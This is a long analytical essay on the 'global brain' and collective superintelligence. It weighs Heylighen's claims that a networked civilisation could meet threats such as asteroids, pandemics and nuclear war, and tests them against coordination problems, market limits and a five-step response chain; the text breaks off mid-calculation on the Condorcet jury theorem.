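# The global brain and global catastrophes: whether a networked civilisation could protect itself

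## What a global brain is, and what withstanding a catastrophe requires

The global brain is the distributed intelligence that, according to its proponents, emerges from all the people and machines on the world's communication networks. Its order would arise from local interactions, with no government, company or computer in charge. This process is called self-organisation, and a path forms across a field in the same way when many walkers each take the shortest route. A related idea is the superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. Biologists sometimes describe an ant colony this way. Writers on the global brain apply the word to global society, with the communication network as its nervous system and its factories, roads and farms as its body.

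This picture of a networked civilisation can lead people to infer that it could handle any threat, even an asteroid on course for Earth. Critics answer that being able to prevent a disaster does not mean a civilisation will do so, and that parts with competing goals may fail to act together.

Many of the working definitions come from Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* calls the term a metaphor for the collectively intelligent network of people, computers, knowledge bases and communication links. Elsewhere Heylighen goes further and defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the Internet. *The Global Brain* describes distributed intelligence as a problem-solving ability that resides in no single person or computer but emerges from coordinated interactions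 among them. This definition takes coordination as given, but critics dispute whether billions of people with different interests do coordinate.

### From Spencer's social organism to the learning web

Vidal (2021) traces comparisons between a society and a body back through Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* to the ancient Greeks. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this comparison at length in *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896), but he did not extend it to a social brain. He argued that societies grow like animals, becoming more complex and developing parts that increasingly depend on one another. In the passage that Heylighen quotes, however, Spencer observes that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal but spread through all the members of a society.

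H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everyone could consult. Wells expected this shared knowledge to give humanity a common purpose, and so lead to world peace. The first step of this argument is weak, because two governments can agree on how much carbon dioxide the air contains and still disagree about who should emit less.

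Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the idea a spiritual form in works published mostly after his death in 1955. He held that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness together. After the biosphere, he thought, comes the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought and communication in which humanity would eventually unite. Vidal calls the global brain "almost synonymous" with the noosphere, although most later authors have dropped the theology.

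The name comes from Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who used it in a 1982 book. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) restates one of his arguments, that several times in evolution a new level of organisation has appeared when a system reached about ten billion tightly but flexibly coupled units. A simple cell has roughly that many atoms, excluding water, and the human cortex, which handles perception and thought, has roughly that many nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the next level might be close.

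Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and points out that the human brain has closer to 100 billion neurons than 10 billion. The correction is a little unfair, since Russell's figure was for the cortex alone, but the analogy is coarse. A match between two large numbers does not explain how or why people would form a new level of organisation, and the world's population has since passed eight billion without any obvious transition.

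Mayer-Kress and Barczys added to Russell's account by treating computers as information-processors in their own right, rather than as the wiring between human minds. They also made size only one of four conditions for a global brain, along with the density of connections, the type of connections and the level of activity. They predicted a sudden change once the network crossed some threshold in these conditions. They expected the result to solve problems in a decentralised way, to be robust against many disturbances, and to develop automatic responses to some external threats, as the blood-brain barrier keeps toxins out of the brain. All of this rests on an analogy with biological brains that they called imperfect. They closed by asking, without answering, what drives the parts of a brain to work together for the survival of the whole organism, and whether society could have an equivalent.

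A year later Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to turn the metaphor into software. They designed algorithms for a web whose links grow stronger when people often follow them, as connections between neurons do when a brain learns. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Heylighen wrote in 2000, describes these algorithms, along with the work of the mathematician Ben Goertzel, as apparently the first concrete methods for making the Internet brain-like.

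In an interview with Goertzel published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Heylighen says that the global brain is already here to some degree and still to come to some degree. But he concludes that humanity does not yet qualify as a superorganism, because evolution seldom turns competing individuals into a cooperating whole. Free riders, who profit from the efforts of others and contribute nothing, keep getting in the way. If the global brain is partly here, its successes and failures in recent disasters are evidence about it, which they would not be if it lay wholly in the future.

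### Collective superintelligence

Proponents expect the global brain to become far more intelligent than any person. The usual vocabulary for such claims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes minds that think faster than ours, minds that think better, and collectives. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises his definition of a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, says that adding more intellects or organising them better can improve such a system. It also notes that collectives do best on tasks that split into parts, which members can work on at the same time.

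A collective superintelligence does not have to be global, since a single company or a data centre full of AI programs could qualify. The global brain includes everyone on the network, so it also includes all their conflicts.

The problem with Bostrom's definition is the word "current". He ties the threshold to the performance of the early twenty-first century, and allows that humanity today might come close to superintelligence if measured against the Pleistocene. This is odd, because people usually call a machine superintelligent when it greatly outperforms a human being at nearly everything, and Walmart or South Korea arguably passed that test long ago. Bostrom does not count them because he compares collectives with existing collectives, so the same word names quite different levels of ability. If something momentous happens when an AI system reaches a certain level, we would expect something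 similar when an organisation reaches it, or at least an explanation of why not.

Bostrom's relative measure is defensible because it suits his main worry, a system that could overpower everyone alive when it appears. A machine that would have astonished people in 2014 poses no such danger in 2100 if everyone else has caught up.

For natural disasters, though, the relative measure is of little use. Deflecting an asteroid takes the same force however much more intelligent people have become. A system must be able to do a particular job before a particular date, and one that is "vastly better than anything in 2014" might still be unable to.

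Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that collective superintelligence has already existed for thousands of years. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individuals lack. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they can improve their own step of it. Weyl and Bostrom differ mostly because Weyl measures superintelligence against a lone individual, while Bostrom measures it against the best existing collective.

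Heylighen partly agrees with Weyl. In the IEET interview he says that culture is already a collective intelligence or global brain, though it reacts and evolves much more slowly than the one he expects from the Internet. But if superintelligence is that old, it has not been enough to keep people safe. Medieval Europe had a church, universities, guilds and trading cities, and the Black Death still killed about a third of its people, perhaps more. A proponent can fairly reply that medieval Europe had no germ theory or fast communication, but the claim is then about having the right knowledge in time rather than intelligence in general.

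### The argument that a networked civilisation is safe

The case for safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network of people and machines is becoming one intelligence.
2. That intelligence will far exceed ours.
3. An intelligence that capable will meet any threat.
4. So a networked civilisation is safe.

Heylighen comes close to asserting all three premises. The definitions above supply the first. For the second, he told Goertzel in the IEET interview that the global brain's solutions will eventually be so good that any individual human intelligence "pales in comparison". For the third, he writes in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (Heylighen, 2013) that the global brain will function to tackle all challenges facing the superorganism.

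He holds a more qualified version of this conclusion. The same work lists serious dangers on the way, and his earlier paper *The Global Superorganism* (2007) names nuclear war and an asteroid impact as the sort of catastrophe that could stop the superorganism from developing. This suggests he does not think the system could be relied on to defeat such threats. Principia Cybernetica also states that technology alone will not solve global problems and that human self-destruction "remains a real possibility". The numbered argument therefore goes further than anything its best-known advocate has endorsed. It is still worth setting out, because readers are likely to infer it from talk of an omnipotent global intelligence, and because each objection applies to a different part of it.

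Conflict of interest is an objection to premise 1. Protection from a worldwide disaster is a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it, so each country has a reason to leave the others to provide it. If enough countries do so, the result is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. A network whose members behave like this is not one intelligence in the sense the argument requires. AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, raise the same doubt if they have goals of their own. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, might rescue the premise, but it would mean giving up the claim that no one is in control.

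One objection to premise 2 is that links between people can spread mistakes as well as knowledge, so more connection need not mean more intelligence. Heylighen also argues in the IEET interview that intelligence is only a partial order, since a hedgehog may solve problems that a magpie cannot, and the magpie may solve others that the hedgehog cannot, in which case neither is more intelligent. He still thinks a mature global brain would be much more intelligent than any single human. But a system can be far better than us at most problems and no better at the one that matters, in which case premise 3 does not follow from premise 2.

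Premise 3 also requires that capability lead to action. The physicist Mark Boslough (2016) jokingly asks whether dinosaurs with the science and technology to deflect their asteroid would have had the will to do it, or would have squabbled over who pays and who benefits. Physical limits could also make the premise fail, since no amount of thinking helps if the warning comes too late for anyone to act.

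Cascading failures, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail in turn, threaten the conclusion more directly. The connections that make the network intelligent may also bring it down, and Heylighen puts this first among the dangers he lists. The argument also has a gap in timing, because its premises describe what the network is becoming while its conclusion describes what the network is now. It therefore doesn't cover a disaster that arrives before the intelligence matures.

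### The response chain

To survive a threat, a civilisation must detect it, understand it, agree on a response, act in time, and keep working despite damage. This report calls these five tasks the response chain and uses them because "meeting a threat" is too vague to test.

Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption throws enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests across a hemisphere. Satellites and seismometers detect the eruption within minutes. Scientists then have to work out how far temperatures will fall and where food will run short. Grain-exporting countries have to agree to go on selling when their own voters would prefer them to hoard. Farmers have to switch crops before the planting season closes, and ships have to move the stocks. Meanwhile, ports, banks and governments have to keep functioning among hungry and frightened people.

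The tasks differ in kind, and a communication network helps more with some than with others. In Principia Cybernetica's example of controlling infectious disease, observers and sensors would feed data into the global brain, which would find the underlying trends and send the results to whoever is responsible for acting on them. The network would therefore handle detection and understanding, while people and institutions would do the rest. The FAQ says the network could help them reach a consensus and carry out the plan, but does not guarantee that they will.

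A made-up calculation shows why this matters. Imagine a civilisation that completes each of the five steps 90% of the time, and suppose that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another no more or less likely. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Now let a superb network of sensors raise detection to certainty. Four steps remain at 90%, and the total rises only to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or 66%. Perfect understanding on top of perfect detection brings it to 73%.

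Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because good understanding makes agreement easier and damage to communications could disrupt several steps at once. If each step still works 90% of the time, the chance that all five work could lie anywhere between 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, and 90%, if they always fail together. Proponents can also argue that a global brain would improve all five steps together. The arithmetic allows for this, since at 98% each the whole chain holds about 90% of the time. But they would need evidence about agreement, action and endurance as well as detection and analysis.

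The last step requires robustness, the ability of a system to keep working while it is being damaged. Resilience is the ability to recover afterwards. The Internet is robust when it sends data around a broken node without users noticing. An electricity grid that goes dark for two days and then comes back is resilient, but the outage may be fatal to someone on a ventilator. The literature does not always use these terms carefully. When *The Global Superorganism* describes the superorganism's development as "quite robust", it means that the trend towards global integration would be hard to stop. This is little evidence of how well an integrated society would function during a disaster.

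A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its long-term potential. Resilience helps greatly in the first case because survivors can rebuild and do better next time. It is no help once an existential catastrophe has happened, so the response chain has to work every time. A civilisation with a 99% chance of surviving each existential threat would have only about a 60% chance of surviving fifty independent ones.

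## Heylighen's argument that a planetary network could meet every threat

Heylighen bases his argument on processes that he thinks already coordinate people without anyone directing them. Transport and communication are becoming less wasteful. People leave traces that guide other people, links on the web can strengthen with use, and prices steer production. He expects that once a fast enough network joins these processes, the result will be an intelligence that can deal with whatever society encounters.

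### Falling friction

Heylighen uses "friction" to mean whatever wastes matter, energy or information as it moves from one place to another. Competition keeps reducing friction, because a firm that delivers the same product with less effort drives out its rivals. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he calls this tendency to do more with less "ephemeralization", a word he borrows from the inventor Buckminster Fuller. His most striking example is the speed of messages. A 10,000-byte letter that spent a month on horseback travelled at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second and the first computer links of the 1960s about 300, while fibre-optic cables carry billions.

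Lower friction also lengthens chains of cause and effect. If you hit the first in a row of billiard balls, each ball strikes the next until friction stops the motion, so the motion reaches more balls on a smoother table. Similarly, a poor harvest that once affected only one region can now move share prices and put people out of work on other continents.

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen sees drawbacks as well as benefits in low friction, which he compares to ice that suits skaters better than pedestrians. Low friction speeds up negative feedback, in which a system opposes a change, as the body does by sweating when it overheats. Corrections can then start while the problem is still small. But low friction also speeds up positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, as when falling share prices frighten more people into selling.

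Heylighen expects the stabilising effect to be stronger in the long run, because the damage creates pressure for new controls. He cites the bloodstream as a precedent. It carried microbes around the body as efficiently as nutrients until animals evolved white blood cells to fight the microbes.

That precedent supports the forecast less than it seems to, because white blood cells evolved through the deaths of a great many animals from infections, while the survivors passed on better defences. There is only one global society, and it cannot learn in this way from a catastrophe that destroys it. Heylighen forecasts that falling friction will make society more robust "if short-term catastrophes can be avoided". With that condition, he assumes a large part of the answer to whether the network can avoid catastrophes.

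Heylighen could reply that selection works on the parts of society as well as on the whole. Firms, technologies and rules that perform badly disappear, and society carries on with better ones. This is true, but in his own account the parts adapt mostly to each other, and the environment of the whole system has only a small, indirect effect on them. A grain trader who ignores his customers will be out of business within a year, but ignoring supervolcanoes will almost certainly never hurt his career.

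### Traces in a shared medium

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Biologists first described it in termites, but ants are the easiest example. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home. Other ants follow the scent and add their own, until the colony has a well-marked route that no ant planned. The ants don't need to intend to cooperate, or even know that the others exist.

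Heylighen distinguishes two forms of stigmergy. Quantitative stigmergy ranks existing options, as the strength of a scent trail ranks routes to food. Qualitative stigmergy creates something new, as when each wasp adds cells to a nest that other wasps have begun. In both cases, the medium gradually takes over coordination. For example, dirt tracks became streets whose lanes, signs and traffic lights now direct drivers. He expects the Internet to develop in the same way, and eventually to control people's interactions so that they help each other as much as possible.

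He also thinks stigmergy offers a way around the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this standard model, two people each do better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He reasons that an agent and its medium need different resources and therefore do not compete. They can settle into a relationship that benefits both, and any unsustainable relationship will eventually end.

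This does not remove the dilemma, because the agents still compete with each other through the medium. Two fishing fleets that share a sea, for example, each have a reason to take the fish before the other does. Heylighen's argument establishes that bad arrangements end, but not that they end well. Overfishing is unsustainable and does eventually stop, but sometimes only because there are no fish left.

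Stigmergy also depends on repetition. The first ant wanders more or less at random, and the trail becomes reliable only after many trips. Society gets millions of chances to learn how to route parcels, but it may get only one chance to deflect a particular asteroid.

Heylighen admits that the Internet had made little progress on this when he was writing. It had grown too quickly to develop good rules for coordinating its users, so its efficiency was still mostly technical, not social. He says that a newly discovered way to avoid the flu could in principle improve lives around the world within days, but that the discovery would more likely be lost among less relevant information.

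### Links that strengthen with use

The learning web that Heylighen and Bollen designed was partly an answer to this problem. *The Global Superorganism* gives its exact rule, which comes from psychologist Donald Hebb. The link from document A to document B strengthens when many people read B shortly after A; otherwise it weakens and may disappear. Documents that belong together would end up directly linked, even if they started far apart.

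A program can then use these links to search by association. It starts at the pages closest to a problem and passes some of their "activation" along each link in proportion to the link's strength, so pages with several strong connections to the problem receive the most. Heylighen and Bollen's prototype produced "office" when they gave it "building", "work" and "paper". Nobody had applied their algorithm to the whole web, but Heylighen considers Google's PageRank similar, since it treats a page as important if important pages link to it.

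All of this gathers what people already know, which can be extremely useful in a disaster, when the person with the answer and the person with the problem may live on different continents. But a link records only that readers went from one page to another, and they may have done so because the second page was true, frightening or funny. Heylighen says that a search will probably return a reliable solution if one exists and the user describes the problem accurately. A threat that nobody has faced before may have no known solution, and users may be unable to describe it accurately.

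He also calls decision-making the hardest function to automate. For example, a program can find the right page about an erupting volcano without deciding who should evacuate.

### The market as a control system

Heylighen uses the market as his model for decisions that no individual makes. He takes his account of control from the psychologist William Powers, who explained behaviour as a continual attempt to bring what an organism perceives closer to what it wants. The organism notices a deviation from its goal, acts to reduce it, and repeats the process with whatever deviation remains. A thermostat works on the same principle.

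Heylighen argues that a market is a loop of this kind, with its parts spread across the whole economy and no single person or firm in control. The goal is for supply to meet demand, and the price shows how far apart they are. Producers respond to a high price by making more, which brings the price down.

An invented example shows how the mechanisms work together. Suppose a landslide closes a mine that supplies 5% of the world's copper. Its customers turn to other sellers, who raise their prices. Within minutes, traders everywhere can see the increase. A mine on another continent adds a night shift. Scrap dealers offer more for old cable, so demolition crews strip more of it out of buildings. An engineer who designs air conditioners looks for a way to use aluminium instead and finds a guide that other engineers have linked to. She links to it too, which makes it easier for the next engineer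 to find. Most of these people have never heard of the landslide, and nobody has ordered any of them to protect the copper supply.

How much of the shortage remains depends on how strongly people respond. Let *s* be the remaining shortage, in percentage points of the normal supply, and suppose that each point calls forth four points of extra copper or reduced use. Then

s = 5 − 4s, so s = 1.

The response removes four-fifths of the shortage. The last point of shortage has to remain, because without it the price would fall back to normal and the night shift would end. If each point of remaining shortage produced 99 points of response instead of four, the shortage would shrink to 0.05%. This is what Powers means by saying that effective control requires amplification, and Heylighen expects falling friction to provide more of it.

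Lower friction also helps speculators. If traders hoard because the price is rising, and each percentage point of shortage adds half a point of demand, then an initial 5% shortage doubles to 10% (s = 5 + 0.5s, where s is the final shortage in percent).

When the copper market works, it performs nearly the whole response chain on its own, because a shortage immediately costs some people money and lets others profit by relieving it. Protection from an asteroid, however, is a public good, so no price rises as the asteroid approaches, or at least none that would pay for a spacecraft to deflect it.

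Heylighen accepts that markets produce speculative bubbles and disregard side effects such as pollution, and that only an outside body, the government, can correct them with taxes, rules and subsidies. This concession considerably weakens his argument, because markets would leave protection against a threat to everyone to government, and there is no world government.

### Why he thinks the intelligence must be distributed

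Many people who expect superhuman intelligence think it will arise in a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning in 2010. If people can build an AI system somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that system should be able to build a better one, and so on until the result far exceeds any human mind.

Heylighen replied in a 2012 paper, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, arguing that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange between an agent's senses, its actions and the outside world. A program that improved itself in isolation would lack this exchange. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only if it is distributed across a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

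In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen also draws on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he takes to mean that a controller overseeing every part of a complex system would have to be at least as complex as all the parts combined. It is therefore more sensible to delegate. A hospital's managers, for example, tell the cleaners which rooms to clean and how clean they should be, and leave the rest to them. Soviet planners tried and failed to work out centrally how many shoes the population needed.

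These are good reasons to doubt a sealed computer or an all-seeing ministry, but they don't show that the intelligence has to include everyone. A company can give an AI system plenty of contact with the world through cameras, web access and robots, and still be its only owner. Goertzel expects engineered AI systems to become superhuman in their own right.

Delegation also works less well when the parts have to work together on a single task. Hospital cleaners can each look after their own floor, but two countries deflecting an asteroid have to agree on which way to push it.

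### "Return to Eden?"

The boldest statement of the case comes from Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, the paper with the subtitle *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*. He claims there that the global brain's abilities will exceed ours by so much that the traditional attributes of God describe them best. He gives each attribute a practical meaning:

- **Omniscience:** it knows everything needed to solve our problems.
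- **Omnipresence:** it is available anywhere and at any time.
- **Omnipotence:** it can provide any product or service at negligible cost.
- **Omnibenevolence:** it aims at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

Heylighen's definitions of terms such as "omnipotent" are much more modest than the words suggest. A global brain that was omnipotent in his sense could supply a cheap spacecraft to stop an asteroid, but the spacecraft would still have to reach it in time, whereas an omnipotent God could stop the asteroid by wishing it.

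Taken literally, Heylighen's claim about "all challenges" would include an asteroid, but the benefits he describes are abundance, peace and the chance for people to develop their abilities. *The Global Superorganism* mentions objects from space only twice. Heylighen first credits the atmosphere with protecting society from meteorites, and compares society to a hermit crab, which shelters in a shell it did not have to make. This is reasonable for small meteorites, but the atmosphere would do very little to stop an asteroid several kilometres across. He later warns of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war in the paper's conclusion.

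*Return to Eden?* lists four dangers. The first is cascading failures, and the second is what Heylighen calls psychological parasites, which spread through the network and make people lose touch with reality. The third is that people may lose abilities because they live passive and unnatural lives, and the fourth is a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast.

All four arise inside society and would damage different parts of the response chain. A population that has lost touch with reality will struggle to understand a threat or agree on what to do. The loss of abilities matters most when the network goes down, since people who have relied on it for everything may not know how to purify water or find their way. Heylighen says nobody can predict the precise effect of such disturbances, because small causes can have disproportionately large effects in such a system.

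He proposes a range of precautions, including a "global immune system". *The Global Superorganism* suggests what he means. An immune system recognises and expels whatever does not obey the organism's rules, whether it comes from outside, like a microbe, or inside, like a cancer cell. Society already has police, courts and armies for this purpose, and computer scientists have tried to build software that detects intruders as white blood cells do.

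The analogy works well for computer viruses but less well for hurricanes, which Heylighen also lists among the invaders. People survive hurricanes with forecasts, sea walls and evacuations, not by expelling them.

Psychological parasites raise a more awkward problem, because somebody would have to decide which ideas are parasites and which are merely unpopular. They might well misclassify the ideas of the conservatives Heylighen discusses, and the network would then attack part of itself, as the immune system does in autoimmune disease.

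### A safe destination and a dangerous road

Heylighen's promise that a global brain could meet all challenges is compatible with his warning about asteroids if the promise applies to a mature global brain and the warning to the period before it matures. *Return to Eden?* makes this distinction explicitly, placing the dangers on the road to utopia. In the abstract of a 2015 talk, Heylighen again mentions many dangers on the road but still calls his scenario "fundamentally optimistic".

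The transition to a global brain may become more dangerous before it becomes safer. Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, warned that social evolution had become harder to control, "raising the risks of major catastrophes". Hurrying through this period seems unwise for most of the dangers that concern him. Two of those in *Return to Eden?*, the cascades and the backlash, probably get worse when change is fast. A shorter transition would leave less time for an asteroid to strike, but one large enough to end civilisation is extremely unlikely to arrive in any given few decades.

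One of his two examples of a fatal catastrophe, an asteroid, comes from outside the superorganism. The other, nuclear war, is something its parts would do to each other, so a mature global brain could be safe from it only if it had already dealt with the conflicts among its members. Heylighen expects this to happen. Utopia or Dystopia's *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist* (2013) quotes him writing in 2002 that the global brain "will moreover help eliminate conflicts".

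In *The Global Superorganism*, he gives reasons for this besides a predicted consensus on values. A country that withdraws from the global system loses access to products, knowledge and technology, and falls behind. He thinks even a large bloc of countries would fall behind, because small differences in the speed of progress grow until the slower bloc has to open up, as the communist countries eventually did. But Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, thinks that separate, competing superorganisms have become more likely since Heylighen wrote. A bloc that is falling behind can also decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning, instead of opening up.

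### What he argues and what he extrapolates

Heylighen supports the mechanisms with arguments and real examples, such as markets relieving shortages and ants finding food. But he relies mostly on trends to argue for the system's maturity.

Heylighen (1997) observed that several trends were accelerating hyperbolically, which is faster than exponential growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, whereas in hyperbolic growth the intervals shrink. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, the next 4 and so on, the quantity becomes infinite after 32 years. He expected a fundamental transition in the first half of the twenty-first century, though not that anything would actually become infinite. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* puts the transition at around 2040.

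Curves like this have been poor predictors. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, another cybernetician, and two colleagues fitted one to world population growth, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade later.

Heylighen answers that information and intelligence do not run out as land and oil do. That may be true, but in the paper with the 2040 forecast he also writes that feeding people, moving things and building things will always take some minimum of matter and energy. The "act in time" step depends on those activities. Even if unlimited intelligence could design a vaccine in an afternoon, factories would still have to fill billions of vials.

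In 2007 Heylighen expected most of the developments in *The Global Superorganism* within 10 to 20 years. That period is nearly over, so we can check some of his shorter-range forecasts. He was right that software would learn people's preferences from the behaviour of similar people, and that it would begin to order products as well as find them. He also predicted automated tunnels that would carry goods from warehouses to people's basements, but these have not become a normal part of cities. His forecasts were mostly better about handling information than about moving physical objects, roughly as his own remark about matter and energy would suggest.

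Heylighen has not always been so confident. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he claims only that the system may be able to tackle global problems, and adds that it will create new ones. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017) introduced a set of papers that aimed to help guide the transition, which people would have less need to do if self-organisation could be relied on to reach Eden by itself.

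### From intelligence to benevolence

Even if the global brain becomes as capable as Heylighen expects, we would still need to know whose problems it would solve.

According to *The Global Superorganism*, the superorganism's goals emerge from the aggregate demand of the public. But market demand gives more weight to people with more money, so it does not measure the greatest happiness of the greatest number. A cat owner in Brussels can outbid a starving farmer for the same fish. People not yet born cannot bid at all, although they have the most to lose from an existential catastrophe.

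Heylighen's account of evolution does not show that a global brain would protect individual people. He holds that whatever natural selection produces has its own survival, reproduction and development as its implicit goal. A global brain that evolved as he describes would presumably look after itself first. It would have some reason to look after people, since they are its parts, but the human body has the same reason to look after its cells and still discards billions of them every day.

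He has better arguments than this. One is that the superorganism benefits from free and varied members, just as an ant colony finds more food if some ants wander off the trail. Another is that greater mutual dependence makes it harder for any dictator or company to dominate the rest. He also thinks the superorganism has an interest in suppressing war, famine and disease in its most remote regions as well as at its centre. This is convincing for infectious diseases, which spread, but much less so for famine, which can kill many people in one place without causing much trouble elsewhere.

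Together, these arguments suggest that a global brain would treat people well as long as doing so was useful to it, which is less than omnibenevolence is supposed to mean.

### From intelligence to action

Cadell Last, who worked with Heylighen's group in Brussels, has developed the political side of the theory. In his summary of *Return to Eden?* for HuffPost (2014), he claims that we can now "define the specific mechanisms that could realize a new world", but describing a mechanism does not give anyone a reason to use it.

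In P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Last criticises a talk that Bostrom gave at the United Nations about the dangers of advanced AI. He objects that a focus on existential risk leads towards rigid control by small, hierarchical elites. He would prefer to replace the state with distributed mechanisms and capital with open access. Fear of catastrophe can justify a great deal of central control, but open access is a weak defence against any threat that a single person could set off, because it gives the dangerous technique to everyone, including the least careful user.

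The Australian science writer Julian Cribb makes the most direct claim about action. In the press item *Humans are 'learning to think as a species'* (2017), he compares people on the Internet to the nerve cells of a foetus, which connect in the second trimester and form a mind. He believes that an Earth-sized mind is now forming in the same way, "capable of thought, reason and resolute action" against existential threats. The threats he names include climate change, famine, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, but not asteroids.

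The nerve cells of a foetus share the same genes, and none of them can profit by letting the others die. Heylighen recognises that people are different. He explains that insects cooperate readily because the members of a colony are close relatives, whereas humans remain torn between their own interests and those of the group.

Cribb also says only that the Earth-sized mind is *capable* of resolute action. He thinks practical solutions to all his threats already exist, and that the difficulty is that some governments and big corporations put their short-term interests first. He expects the Internet to replace these institutions with an "Earth-sized democracy", but he doesn't explain how, and these same institutions own most of the power stations, vaccine factories and missiles.

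## Whether connecting people makes them better at solving problems together

Heylighen's learning web and Cribb's Earth-sized mind both rest on the idea that linking people makes them more intelligent as a group. Researchers have tested this, usually on groups small enough to fit in one room. Two proposals apply the idea to the survival of civilisation, one much more cautiously than the other.

### Williams: one missing system behind every risk

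In *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?*, Andy E. Williams of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi argues that they are. By general collective intelligence, or GCI, he means a system that would organise people into a single problem-solver, potentially far more capable than any one of them.

Williams starts from the claim that human intelligence let people represent value abstractly as money, which they could store and exchange, and so affect the planet more than any other species. But he thinks that above a certain level of complexity, neither individuals nor groups as now organised can reliably define a problem, let alone solve it. A GCI would raise that limit by letting a group reuse reasoning from one field wherever else it applied. Williams places existential risks above the present limit, so he attributes them all to the lack of a GCI.

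This follows only if people fail to prevent catastrophes because they cannot understand them. Williams states that condition but doesn't defend it. It may hold for advanced AI, his main example, but it doesn't hold for nuclear war, because every government with nuclear weapons already knows that not firing them would prevent one. Even if a good enough GCI would prevent every catastrophe, the catastrophes would not all be the same problem, just as burglary isn't a lack of foresight even though police who could foresee every burglary could prevent it.

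Williams leaves out the gap between knowing a solution and carrying it out. He comes close when he suggests that a GCI could work out how cooperation on one thing helps with everything else, in enough detail to give everyone a sufficient incentive to take part. But this assumes that people will cooperate once they understand the benefits. Explanation helps people who are mistaken about their own interests, but it doesn't motivate free riders, who already understand theirs. A later post, *Why solving existential risks related to AI might require …*, describes people competing to impose their own approach on a group, but they disagree about which strategy is best rather than who should bear the burden.

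The platform is also "hypothetical", as Williams describes it in the abstract of *Turning the cacophony of the Internet's Tower of Babel*. Williams accepts in the same abstract that adding more opinions to a group, or more varied ones, need not produce a more intelligent opinion, so even Williams does not think that connection is enough by itself.

### Yang and Sandberg: a balancing pole

*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) claims only that better collective intelligence would lower many risks at once. It compares civilisation to a tightrope walker. You could study each gust of wind that might knock her off, or give her a balancing pole, which helps against all of them. The outcomes of pandemics, wars and failed harvests all depend partly on how well groups gather information and act on it.

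Yang and Sandberg's evidence includes a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, put up ten weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in less than nine hours. It had promised money to anyone who found a balloon, and also to whoever had recruited the finder, so people had a reason to pass the message on. Yang and Sandberg conclude that networks could find the carriers of a disease with similar speed. That is plausible for detection, but a carrier who would lose two weeks' wages might not want to be found.

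Yang and Sandberg know that people have conflicting goals, and they treat the differences as a resource. Each fish in a school senses different water and prefers a different direction, yet the school responds to a much wider area than any one fish can sense. But a fish that leaves the school is likely to be eaten, so all the fish gain by staying together, whichever way the school turns. A country that leaves a costly agreement, by contrast, may do better than the countries that stay. Yang and Sandberg define the task of collective intelligence as processing scattered information "in order to reach common goals", so they assume that the group has common goals.

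Two of their other remarks count more against the global brain than for it. They write that collective intelligence rarely emerges on its own, and usually needs suitable abilities, platforms and incentives. They also think distributed groups adapt faster than central authorities during a disaster. But they think top-down control may be better for preparation and recovery, especially when a severe catastrophe must be avoided no matter what, which is true of every existential catastrophe.

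Still, the balancing pole is a reasonable idea. Whether a denser network would supply one depends on what connection does to a group's judgement.

### A hundred and one judges

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

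Take 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98.

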